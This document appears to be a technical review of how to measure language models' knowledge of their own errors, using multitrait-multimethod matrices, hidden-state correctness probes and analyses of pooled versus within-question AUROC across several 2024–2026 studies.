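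### An invented matrix

The smallest matrix has two traits and two methods. In this example, the traits are monitoring, which is the model's recognition that its own answer is wrong, and judging how difficult a question is. The methods are a probe and stated confidence. A model answers 1,000 questions, and the researcher records four scores for each answer, one for each combination of trait and method. Higher scores mean that an error seems more likely or the question seems harder.

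- Probe-monitoring is the output of a probe that has learned to predict whether the answer is wrong.
- Probe-difficulty is the output of another probe on the same hidden states, which has learned to predict how many other solvers get the question wrong.
- Stated monitoring is 100 minus the model's percentage confidence in its own answer.
- Stated difficulty is 100 minus the model's percentage confidence that a typical solver would get the question right.

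| | Probe-monitoring | Probe-difficulty | Stated monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-difficulty | 0.70 | | |
| Stated monitoring | 0.36 | 0.33 | |
| Stated difficulty | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a table:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each same-trait correlation should be higher than the correlations of either measure with a different trait measured by the other method.
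3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses.

The first is a test of convergent validity, and the other three are tests of discriminant validity.

The two monitoring measures converge weakly. Their correlation of 0.36 would almost never arise by chance with 1,000 answers, but they share only 13% of their variance, compared with 30% for the two difficulty measures.

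Monitoring then fails the comparison across methods, because probe-monitoring correlates at 0.36 with the model's doubt about its own answer but at 0.42 with the model's judgment of how hard the question is. The probe may mostly detect hard questions. Difficulty passes the same test, because its correlation across methods, 0.55, is higher than both 0.42 and 0.33.

Monitoring also fails the comparison within methods. Its correlation across methods, 0.36, is far below the 0.70 between the two probes and the 0.50 between the two stated judgements. Difficulty's correlation across methods exceeds the 0.50 but not the 0.70. Checking the pattern of correlations requires at least three traits, and this matrix has only two, with a single correlation between them.

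Some of these failures are more serious than others. Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences would fail the comparison within methods, and the published matrices they collected supported this. By their standards, 0.36 is not especially low either. They considered data from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and their teammates, to be some of the best on personality ratings. For the best traits, the two kinds of rating correlated at between 0.31 and 0.46.

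The 0.42 is damaging because it means the measure correlates more strongly with the wrong trait than with the right one. Campbell and Fiske give an example with nearly the same pattern, a 1956 study of 166 people in which peer ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both an objective measure of intelligence and an objective measure of effort. They thought this tie seriously weakened otherwise impressive evidence.

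However, the gap between 0.36 and 0.42 is small. A difference of that size needs about 870 answers to reach statistical significance, so it would not be significant on a set of 200 problems.

Part of the 0.70 correlation between the probes may also come from how the researcher trained them. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so the labels for the two probes overlap. Training the monitoring probe on right and wrong answers to the same questions would remove that overlap. Campbell and Fiske also advise including traits that should be unrelated, which would make it easier to see how much correlation the method alone produces. A probe for whether the question is about sport or geography might work.

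### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in a measure lowers its correlation with everything else. If we know how reliable two measures are, we can estimate how strongly they would correlate without that error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose stated monitoring has a reliability of 0.50 and probe-monitoring 0.72. The square root of 0.50 × 0.72 is 0.60, so we would expect the two to correlate at no more than 0.60 even if they measured the same thing. The observed correlation of 0.36 therefore implies a true correlation of 0.36/0.60 = 0.60.

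The researcher must correct every cell for random error before comparing any of them. Random error has also lowered the 0.42 in the original table, so comparing that figure with this 0.60 would not show that monitoring passes. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.90 for probe-difficulty and 0.80 for stated difficulty.

| Correlation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, across methods | 0.36 | 0.60 |
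| Difficulty, across methods | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Probe-monitoring with stated difficulty | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Probe-difficulty with stated monitoring | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Monitoring with difficulty, within the probe | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Monitoring with difficulty, within stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Two results change. Monitoring now narrowly passes the comparison across methods, because the unreliability of stated monitoring had been lowering its correlation, but it still fails the comparison within methods. Difficulty's correlation used to exceed the correlation within stated confidence and is now well below it.

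The correction doesn't make the data more precise. With 1,000 answers, the 95% interval around the corrected 0.60 runs from about 0.51 to 0.69, even if we treat the reliabilities as exact. We can't distinguish 0.60 from 0.55 with an interval that wide, so we can't tell from these data whether the monitoring measures pass.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If the model gives both confidence figures in one reply, a chance tendency to answer 80 affects both. Campbell and Fiske point out that such correlated errors raise the correlations within a method. The corrected 0.79 is then too high, which makes monitoring's failure look worse than it is.

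Reliability is better tested by asking for the model's confidence in several different wordings than by repeating an identical request. For a probe, the equivalent is to train it again on different answers. In principle, a model set to choose the most probable token every time will repeat its confidence exactly when the request is identical, which would give a reliability of 1 however much its confidence depended on the wording. In practice, even identical requests can give different results. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, ran GLM-5 twice, three months apart, on the same 598 questions. Its correctness matched between runs on 98.5% of the questions, but its confidence in individual answers correlated at only 0.71.

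### The latent factor model

Reading the table by eye gives a series of passes and failures. A latent factor model instead tries to explain all the correlations at once, by splitting each score into three parts:

score = (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × method) + error

The traits and methods are latent, meaning that nobody observes them and the researcher infers them from the correlations. A loading is the strength of a score's dependence on the trait or method. If all variables are standardised and the traits are independent of the methods, the squared loadings are the shares of the score's variance that come from each. The model then predicts every correlation in the matrix. For different traits measured by different methods, the prediction is:

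(product of the trait loadings × correlation between the traits) + (product of the method loadings × correlation between the methods)

When two scores share a trait, the correlation between the traits becomes 1, and likewise for a shared method.

This makes it possible to estimate how closely the traits themselves are related. If the two methods are independent of each other, everything after the plus sign disappears from the four correlations across methods. The trait loadings then cancel out, leaving:

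correlation between the traits = √[(0.42 × 0.33) / (0.36 × 0.55)] = 0.84

Unreliability also cancels out, so the corrected figures give the same result. On this estimate, monitoring and difficulty share 70% of their variance, so monitoring only just counts as a separate trait. The estimate assumes that the methods are independent. If answer length, for example, affected both methods and added 0.10 to all four correlations, removing that 0.10 would lower the estimated correlation between the traits to 0.79.

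The invented matrix has only six correlations, too few to estimate the ten unknowns in the full model: four trait loadings, four method loadings, one correlation between traits and one between methods. Nobody could tell how much of the 0.70 correlation between the probes is due to the traits and how much to the method. Three traits and three methods give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is enough in principle.

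Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) review the factor model's record in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. Even with enough data, the estimation often fails to reach a solution or gives an impossible one, such as a negative variance. This happens even on simulated data that researchers built to fit the model. Simpler versions, which assume that the methods are uncorrelated or drop one of the method factors, are more stable but represent method effects less fully. Experts don't agree on which version is best.

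Marsh and colleagues suggest a compromise. The researcher measures every combination of trait and method in several ways, uses a factor model only to remove measurement error, and then applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the resulting correlations, with a significance test for each comparison. They demonstrate this on 18,047 school students, with five traits, such as interest and achievement, in each of five subjects. For a language model, the researcher might vary the wording of the confidence question and train probes on different sets of answers. This seems the most practical option, since extra wordings and probes are easy to add.

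A factor model can also fit well when its factors measure the wrong thing, such as a proxy for the size of the language models. Kearns addresses this with a model in which size predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict benchmark scores with some error. On a large set of benchmark results, this removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. A matrix of self-knowledge measures across language models would need similar treatment, because larger models may do better on all the measures for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

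### Correlations across models and across answers

AUROC and flip accuracy each summarise a whole set of answers, so each measure has only one value per model. A researcher can correlate these values across models to see whether models with a high probe AUROC also tend to have a high AUROC for stated confidence. The correlation does not show whether a model is confident in the same answers that the probe flags.

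Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the probe and low stated confidence each flag 60 of them. The two measures might flag the same 60 errors or share only 20, and if their false-alarm rates are the same, their AUROCs would be equal either way. Across many models, the two AUROCs could rise together even if the measures flagged largely different errors in every model. The AUROCs could also be uncorrelated across models that hardly differ in AUROC, even if the measures always flagged the same errors.

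To study whether the measures agree on particular errors, a researcher needs the probe's output, the stated confidence and the difficulty ratings for every answer. Analyzing individual answers also gives far more cases than comparing models. The 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.50 is 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000 answers, but 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 models.

Cacioli compared two AUROCs across twenty models. One was for stated confidence on multiple-choice exam questions, and the other came from a separate set of tasks in which the models were asked to keep or withdraw each answer and to bet on it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.00. Random error in the stated-confidence AUROCs is unlikely to explain this, because AUROCs from two random halves of the exam questions correlated at 0.87 across models.

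Cacioli concludes that the quality of a model's confidence is specific to the format and the task. That may be right, but the comparison changed the questions, the tasks and the form of the reply together, so it can't show that the form of the reply was responsible. With 20 models, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of 0.4.

Reliability also depends on the unit being compared. Cacioli split the exam questions into six subject areas and calculated each model's AUROC in each area. The resulting six-score profiles had a median correlation of only 0.16 between two halves of the data. The same data can therefore support comparisons between whole models but not between subject areas within one model.

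### Missing scores, similar methods and separate skills

Every answer can have a probe score and a stated confidence, but an answer can flip only if the model reconsiders it, and only a wrong solution has a faulty step to find. The choice of which answers to include can therefore create or remove a correlation between measures.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, an error flag marked 310 and the model then changed 229 of those. If the researcher counts every answer the model never reconsidered as "not flipped", being flagged and being flipped correlate at 0.81. The procedure guarantees a high correlation because only flagged answers could flip.

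Leaving out the other 690 answers causes the opposite problem, which statisticians call restriction of range. A sample that includes only high scores has less variation, which tends to lower correlations. Suppose the flag marks the 31% of answers with the highest probe-monitoring scores, and all the scores follow a normal distribution. Among the flagged answers, the correlation between the two monitoring measures drops from 0.36 to about 0.20, while the correlation between the difficulty measures drops only from 0.55 to about 0.45. Campbell and Fiske consider such uneven restriction a more serious hazard than equal restriction on every trait. The selection makes monitoring look even worse relative to difficulty, although the model hasn't changed. A better design has the model reconsider a random sample of all its answers.

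The methods also need to differ. Two probes on the same layer receive the same hidden states and are usually trained on the same labels, so the correlation between them is closer to a measure of reliability than of validity. Campbell and Fiske recommend that methods differ in data source, setting and scoring. A probe and the model's stated confidence differ in at least data source and scoring, so they are one of the better pairs available.

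Deciding what counts as a trait is harder. If detecting an error and correcting it are separate skills, a low correlation between a probe's scores and successful corrections is not a failure of convergence. The matrix should then include detection and correction as separate traits, each measured by at least two methods.

A researcher should decide what counts as a trait and what counts as a method before seeing the results, because the same correlations can support different conclusions under different labels. Campbell and Fiske show this with data from the 1930s in which social intelligence could not be distinguished from mental alertness. They relabelled the table so that the traits were memory, comprehension and vocabulary, and the method was the social or abstract content of the questions. Under these labels, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity, but memory did not.

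Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations for why measures of a supposed trait might not converge: neither method works, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. In the invented matrix, the probe's correlation of 0.42 with stated difficulty suggests that the probe measures something else. In the case of detection and correction, "knowing it is wrong" is quite plausibly not a single trait.

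A construct can also be a deliberate combination of unrelated parts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. If someone defines self-knowledge as a checklist of detecting, reporting and locating errors, they should not expect those items to correlate either, so an MTMM matrix would be the wrong test of that definition.

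### Matrices in research on language models

Researchers have applied MTMM reasoning to language models mostly in work on benchmarks and personality. In the largest of these studies, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks don't form a proper matrix because nobody designed them to measure each concept by each method, so they compared groups of benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks.

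The format of a benchmark often mattered more than the concept it measured. In a regression on how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models, having the same format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for measuring the same concept. When Desai and colleagues divided formats only into benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. They did not remove the effect of general ability, which could account for much of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge but is less likely to explain why format matters so much. In tests of self-knowledge, two confidence measures with the same format may likewise agree because of the format.

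Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) come much closer to a full matrix in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and measured six personality traits in three ways. Each model filled in a questionnaire in character, chose between actions in everyday situations, and wrote free answers that another language model scored. They described each character to the models in five ways, which gave 20 matrices and 360 tests.

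| Criterion | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| The same-trait correlation is significantly above zero | 99% |
| It is higher than the correlations with other traits across methods | 79% |
| It is higher than the correlations with other traits within a method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

On two other datasets, with personas drawn from real conversations with chatbots, 75% and 63% of tests passed all three criteria. These results are good compared with the human data Campbell and Fiske collected, and the average same-trait correlation of 0.73 is high.

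The 68% is an average over traits with very different results. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination passed only 33% of the tests against other traits across methods and only 18% of those within a method. The 360 tests also reuse the same 75 characters, so they are far from independent. One of the five descriptions stated the character's traits outright, which makes agreement easier. Zhang and colleagues warn that all three measures come from the same model, so a shared style of responding could raise the correlations.

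The study solves the problem of having too few models by using characters as its cases, since one model can play many characters. In a test of self-knowledge, the cases can be individual answers.

Other uses of the method are less convincing. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares psychological profiles from two text-analysis tools and finds that scores for the same trait correlate at only 0.06 on average. It takes the equally low correlations between different traits as a sign that each tool distinguishes the traits. But two columns of random numbers would also be nearly uncorrelated, so these low correlations are not evidence of discrimination when the tools don't agree on the same trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates a new questionnaire with an established personality questionnaire, but 25 models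 are few cases and the two questionnaires are very similar methods.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, arrange nine evaluation measures by trait and method, but no method appears under more than one trait, so the arrangement can't separate trait effects from method effects. They also declare the framework invalid for arithmetic, formal logic and code, which rules out many of the tasks used to study error detection.

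Two studies of self-report suggest that the 0.50 correlation within stated confidence in the invented matrix may be too low. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated themselves on several scales, and for most models confidence, ability, effort and understanding all loaded on one factor. For some models, mainly smaller open ones, every scale loaded on a single factor, including the rating of how pleasant the task was. Such a model would probably give similar figures for its doubt about an answer and for the difficulty of the question.

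*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer human surveys and divided the correlations between subscales by the correlations within them. On average, this ratio was too high to count the subscales as distinct in 67% of pairs, compared with 33% for people. One reason was that models tended to pick a point on the scale early and reuse it for similarly worded questions, which would raise the correlation between any two ratings, whatever they were supposed to measure.

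As of December 2026, no published study appears to have built a full matrix for a model's knowledge of its own errors. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) has five tasks, including stating confidence and finding flaws in a chain of reasoning, but each task has its own questions, and the case for the probe's validity is not based on correlations between the tasks. Cacioli (2026) claims convergence between methods in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, but the compared results come from different models and questions.

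The closest attempt may be a 2024 study by Mahaut and colleagues, which *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) names as its nearest predecessor. The study compared four methods of measuring one trait on the same items: stated confidence, the probability of the whole answer, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and hidden-state probes. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske found that most validity research was incomplete in the same way, with either one trait and several methods or several traits and one method. A one-trait design could produce the 0.36 in the invented matrix but not the 0.42 that casts doubt on it.

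## Evidence from hidden states

The best-supported claim about a model's self-knowledge is that its hidden states carry information about its errors. Probes often predict errors better than the model's own reports do, as in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. But a probe could get a high AUROC by detecting hard questions, the model's own assessment of its answer, or the model's uncertainty, rather than errors as such.

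### How a correctness probe works

A researcher who trains a correctness probe has to choose which layer and token to take the hidden states from, and the choice of token limits what the probe can show. At the last token of the question, the model has not started its answer, so the probe can only forecast an error. A probe trained on the last token of the answer could detect an error the model has already made.

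The simplest probes compare two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states for the questions a model got right, do the same for the questions it got wrong, and measure where a new hidden state h falls on the line between the two:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Here w is the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, ‖w‖ is its length, and m is the midpoint between the averages. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and the averages were (4, 1) for right answers and (2, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (3, 1), so a new hidden state of (3.5, 7) scores 0.5, slightly towards the right answers. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages.

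Other researchers use a small neural network or logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Both methods can find patterns that a comparison of averages misses, but they can also find accidental ones, since a hidden state may have more numbers than the researcher has answers.

The test has to use questions that played no part in training. Choosing the layer also requires separate data, because the layer that happens to score best on the test questions will usually do worse on new ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions just to choose the layer, and found that the best one was usually between the middle of the model and its last layer.

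### Forecasting errors from the question alone

Early results on transfer were discouraging. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that probes detected errors well on the dataset they were trained on but failed to generalise to other datasets. They concluded that models do not have one universal representation of truthfulness.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found better transfer, at least for factual questions. They trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reading the hidden state at the last token of the question. They then applied the same probes to other kinds of question.

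For comparison, they asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly. They also trained classifiers to predict each model's errors from a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI system. These classifiers had no access to the model's hidden states.

| Test questions | Probe's lead over the best alternative, in hundredths of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | Slightly behind |
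| Birth years of notable people | 10 to 22 |
| Countries of cities | 5 to 18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 4 to 15 |
| Simple sums | 28 to 39 |
| GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems | No method predicted errors well |

On trivia, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe, so the probe could have reached its AUROC there using only the content of the question. The transfer results are more impressive because a text classifier might learn that a model is bad at questions about opera, which wouldn't help with birth years. A hidden state might reflect how familiar the model is with the subject of a question, which would help with facts of any kind. In line with this, the models that sometimes answered "I don't know" tended to do so on questions with low probe scores.

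Part of the probe's lead may come from its simplicity. The text classifiers used logistic regression or decision trees, which can fit quirks of the trivia questions more closely than a comparison of averages can. Running the same comparison of averages on the text summaries would show how much the hidden states contribute.

The failure on GSM8K is harder to explain. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions in the hidden states. But the probe had its largest lead on simple sums, so arithmetic alone can't be the obstacle. Word problems take several steps, and a model may make its mistake at a step it hasn't begun when the probe reads the question.

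Where these probes succeed, they are evidence of the model's competence, because they show that the hidden states carry information about which factual questions it will probably get wrong. They cannot show that the model knows its answer is wrong, since they read the hidden states before it answers. Each model also answered each question only once, always choosing the most probable token, so the study cannot compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

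### Question difficulty and pooled AUROC

Most studies calculate AUROC over all the answers to all the questions, so differences in question difficulty strongly affect the result. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets the first right nine times and the second right once. A score assigns 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second. Within either question, the score can't distinguish right from wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. Over all twenty answers, its AUROC is 0.9.

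The pooled figure is a weighted average of two others:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

N_same is the number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and A_same is the share of those pairs that the score ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. In the example, all 18 same-question pairs are ties, and the score ranks 81 of the 82 different-question pairs correctly. The pooled AUROC is therefore (18 × 0.5 + 81) / 100 = 0.9.

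Zhou and colleagues applied this formula to measures of token certainty, which use the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. One measure was the gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over a whole solution. For five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the results averaged:

| Pairs of right and wrong answers | Share ranked correctly |
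|---|---|
| From the same question | 0.583 |
| From different questions | 0.801 |
| All pairs (pooled AUROC) | 0.799 |

The pooled AUROC is almost identical to the AUROC for pairs from different questions because those pairs make up 99.05% of the total. If the measure had ranked every same-question pair correctly, the pooled AUROC would have risen by only 0.004. Any large set of questions has this imbalance. With 100 questions, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each, only 1% of pairs come from the same question.

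Both difficulty and error detection can raise the 0.801, since a score that detected errors and ignored difficulty would also rank many different-question pairs correctly. The 0.583 is more informative about errors because difficulty cannot contribute to it.

Some of the gap between the two figures comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well average certainty ranked questions by the model's accuracy on them. That score fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. The AUROC within those questions averaged 0.615, which was not significantly different from 0.666.

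These numbers come from one certainty measure, not a probe, but the formula applies to any score. A probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.8 or even 0.95 may still be unable to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Yuan and colleagues' probes made this distinction clearly for only the smaller of two models.

### The first 48 tokens of a solution

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the fullest test of the difficulty explanation. It studied a single small model, Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The model solved logic puzzles in which it had to decide from some facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of the solution. Kirin excluded solutions that had already stated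 an answer within those 48 tokens.

On the first set of 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, based on the log-probabilities of the same 48 tokens, scored 0.515. Token confidence contains little information about how hard a puzzle is, so Kirin built a second set of 1,164 questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including its length and the number of steps in its proof.

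Kirin also trained DeBERTa, a language model used here as a text classifier, to predict correctness from the question and the same 48 tokens.

| Predictor | First set, all answers | Second set, all answers | Second set, same-question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.530 | – |
| Token confidence and question features | – | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Text classifier | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
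| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.740 |

Across questions in the second set, the simple baseline did as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline had an unfair advantage because one of its six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included this fact because the hidden states also contained it.

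The hidden states seem to contain more information about the puzzle's solution than about the answer the model will give. Kirin trained another probe to predict which of the three options an answer would end in, then applied it to 155 wrong answers. The probe predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model chose 17% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe could not predict which answer would end in which option, so it had apparently learned a property of the question.

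Pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question give the best evidence that the correctness probe detects more than difficulty. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 test pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Across all 237 such pairs in the second set, with each pair scored by a probe trained on other questions, the figure was 71%.

Even so, the probe may have detected how soon a solution would reach its conclusion. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong solution reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Solutions that conclude quickly may be more likely to fail, so a probe could predict errors from signs of an early conclusion even if nothing in the model represented the answer as wrong.

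The information was also available in the text. Given the same 48 tokens, DeBERTa matched the probe within questions, and so did a much simpler classifier based on the frequencies of words and letter sequences, which ranked 75% of the test pairs correctly. These results are strong evidence against privileged access in this task.

The within-question result may not generalize much to other datasets or models. The probe correctly ranked 53% of same-question pairs on GSM8K and 57% of the logic pairs on a sibling of the same model. Both intervals included 50%, but they were too wide to rule out a modest effect.

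Kirin also tested practical uses of the probes. When the model answered only the 70% of questions that a probe on nearly complete solutions rated highest, 92.6% of its answers were right, compared with 88.4% when the questions were selected using simple features such as length and token confidence. Attempts to make the model produce better answers all failed, including steering along probe directions, giving more loops to questions that a probe rated as hard, and light additional training. These failures don't support the claim that the model uses the information, but they don't rule it out either, because the experiments were small and the steering used directions from older probes.

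### Mistakes in training and labelling

Kirin is unusually open about mistakes that could also affect other studies of probes. In earlier work on the same model, Kirin had built several examples from each source item and split them at random into training and test sets, so the probe could do well on the test by recognising items from training. Splitting by question removes this leak. Another scorer, which compared two answers, had learned to prefer whichever came first, and the better answer always came first during testing.

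Earlier versions of the paper also described a probe as "strictly pre-answer" because it read only the text before the line marked "final answer". An audit of 1,557 solutions found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe could therefore have been checking an existing answer rather than forecasting one. The later tests stopped at 48 tokens and excluded solutions that had already given an answer to avoid this problem.

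On GSM8K, the text given to the probe ended at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. This rule was meant to hide the correct number from the probe, but it made the length of the text depend partly on the correctness label. The probe could then predict the label from length alone.

The limit on solution length caused a larger problem. When Kirin repeated the GSM8K test on 600 other problems with the original limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the scoring program could read were right. Many of the "errors" in the original test were probably solutions cut off by the limit, so a probe that predicted long solutions would have seemed to predict mistakes.

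Small changes in labelling can also reverse a comparison. Ouro-RLTT often keeps writing after it has answered, and the first scoring program scored its last answer. Switching to its first answer changed 77 of 1,745 labels in the first set of logic questions. DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.777. The test had only 45 wrong answers under the old labels and 29 under the new ones, so a few labels could make a large difference. The second set is a sounder basis for comparing the two because it was scored on the first answer from the start.

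The baseline can be flawed. Kirin's early combined probes compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few simple features, such as length. On the first 170 logic questions, the simple features kept 0.011% of the weight. This made the combined probe almost the same as the probe on hidden states alone, so comparing the two could not show what the simple features added.

### Separating correctness from the model's own verdict

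A probe that passes the within-question test might still track the model's judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Such a probe would also predict correctness, because models usually judge their right answers to be correct more often than their wrong ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated these possibilities by studying answers that the model had misjudged.

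Lu had four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, answer each question eight times. The questions were either mathematics problems or requests to name the actor who played a given film character. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. A pair stayed in the study only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. This gives four types of response:

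| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Correctness and self-judgement conflict in B, where the model's answer is right but the model judges it wrong, and in C, where the answer is wrong but the model judges it right. A probe for correctness should score B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

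Lu took the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before asking for the verdict, and averaged it within each type. Two directions follow from these averages:

self-judgement direction = ½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness direction = ½ × [(A − C) + (B − D)]

The self-judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, calculated separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged. The correctness direction is the difference between right and wrong answers, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged. Their sum is A − D, the difference between right answers the model endorsed and wrong answers it rejected. A probe trained only on answers the model judged accurately would learn this combined direction.

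Lu calculated both directions on one kind of question and tested them on conflict cases from the other kind. The table gives the AUROC of each direction for the property it was supposed to detect.

| Model | Trained on → tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
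| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction scored above chance every time, from 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction always scored below chance, from 0.167 to 0.441. The correctness direction tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed higher than right answers that the model rejected.

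Lu built an ordinary probe by comparing the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, without using the model's verdicts. Its direction also ranked C above B in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The contrast between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for each answer's length and log-probability, and random directions did not reproduce it.

Even when Lu trained and tested the correctness direction on the same kind of question, it scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where it scored 0.693.

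Lu concludes that a probe's success on new kinds of question does not establish that it detects objective correctness. This follows from the results, but the conflict cases don't support the stronger claim that these probes detect the model's opinion instead of correctness.

### Why one correctness signal would give the same result

Suppose a model's hidden states contain a single, noisy signal of correctness. It varies with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 1.5 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its d′ is 1.5. A probe that reads this signal perfectly has an AUROC of Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86, where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. Suppose the model also uses this signal for its verdict, and endorses an answer whenever the signal is above 0.75. For 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, we would expect:

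| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 773, average signal 1.89 | 227, average signal 0.17 |
| Wrong answers | 227, average signal 1.33 | 773, average signal −0.39 |

The signal is above 0.75 for every endorsed answer and below 0.75 for every rejected one, so the probe ranks all 227 wrong endorsed answers above all 227 right rejected ones. Its AUROC for correctness is exactly 0 on these conflict cases, even though it is 0.86 over all the answers and the signal the probe reads exists only because it reflects correctness.

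Lu's two formulas would not reveal this. With these averages, the self-judgement direction comes to +1.72 and the correctness direction to +0.56, so both point the same way along the same signal. On conflict cases, the self-judgement direction would score a perfect 1 for self-judgement and the correctness direction would score 0 for correctness, which is a more extreme version of what Lu found. The complete reversal doesn't depend on the strength of the signal and would be the same with a d′ of 0.5.

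Selecting the cases by the verdict causes the problem. A right answer becomes a conflict case only if noise pushed its signal down, and a wrong answer only if noise pushed its signal up. Lu's derivation assumes that a hidden state is the sum of a correctness part, a self-judgement part, an interaction between them, and noise that averages zero in each of the four combinations of correctness and verdict. If noise helps decide the verdict, it won't average zero in each group.

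One of Lu's own analyses fits the single-signal explanation. It uses all four types of answer and holds the question fixed. With the verdict also fixed, right answers scored higher than wrong ones on the correctness direction in all eight transfers, by 0.20 to 0.45 standard deviations. With correctness fixed instead, endorsed answers scored higher than rejected ones, by 0.69 to 1.37. The single signal in the example would produce differences of about 0.45 and 1.37, at the top of both ranges.

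That match does not prove that a single signal exists. The verdicts in Lu's data were less accurate than those in the example, with d′ values of roughly 0.3 to 1.4 when calculated from the published counts. A signal of fluency or familiarity could also produce a similar pattern if fluent or familiar answers are more often right. Lu notes that the model's verdict may depend on such cues.

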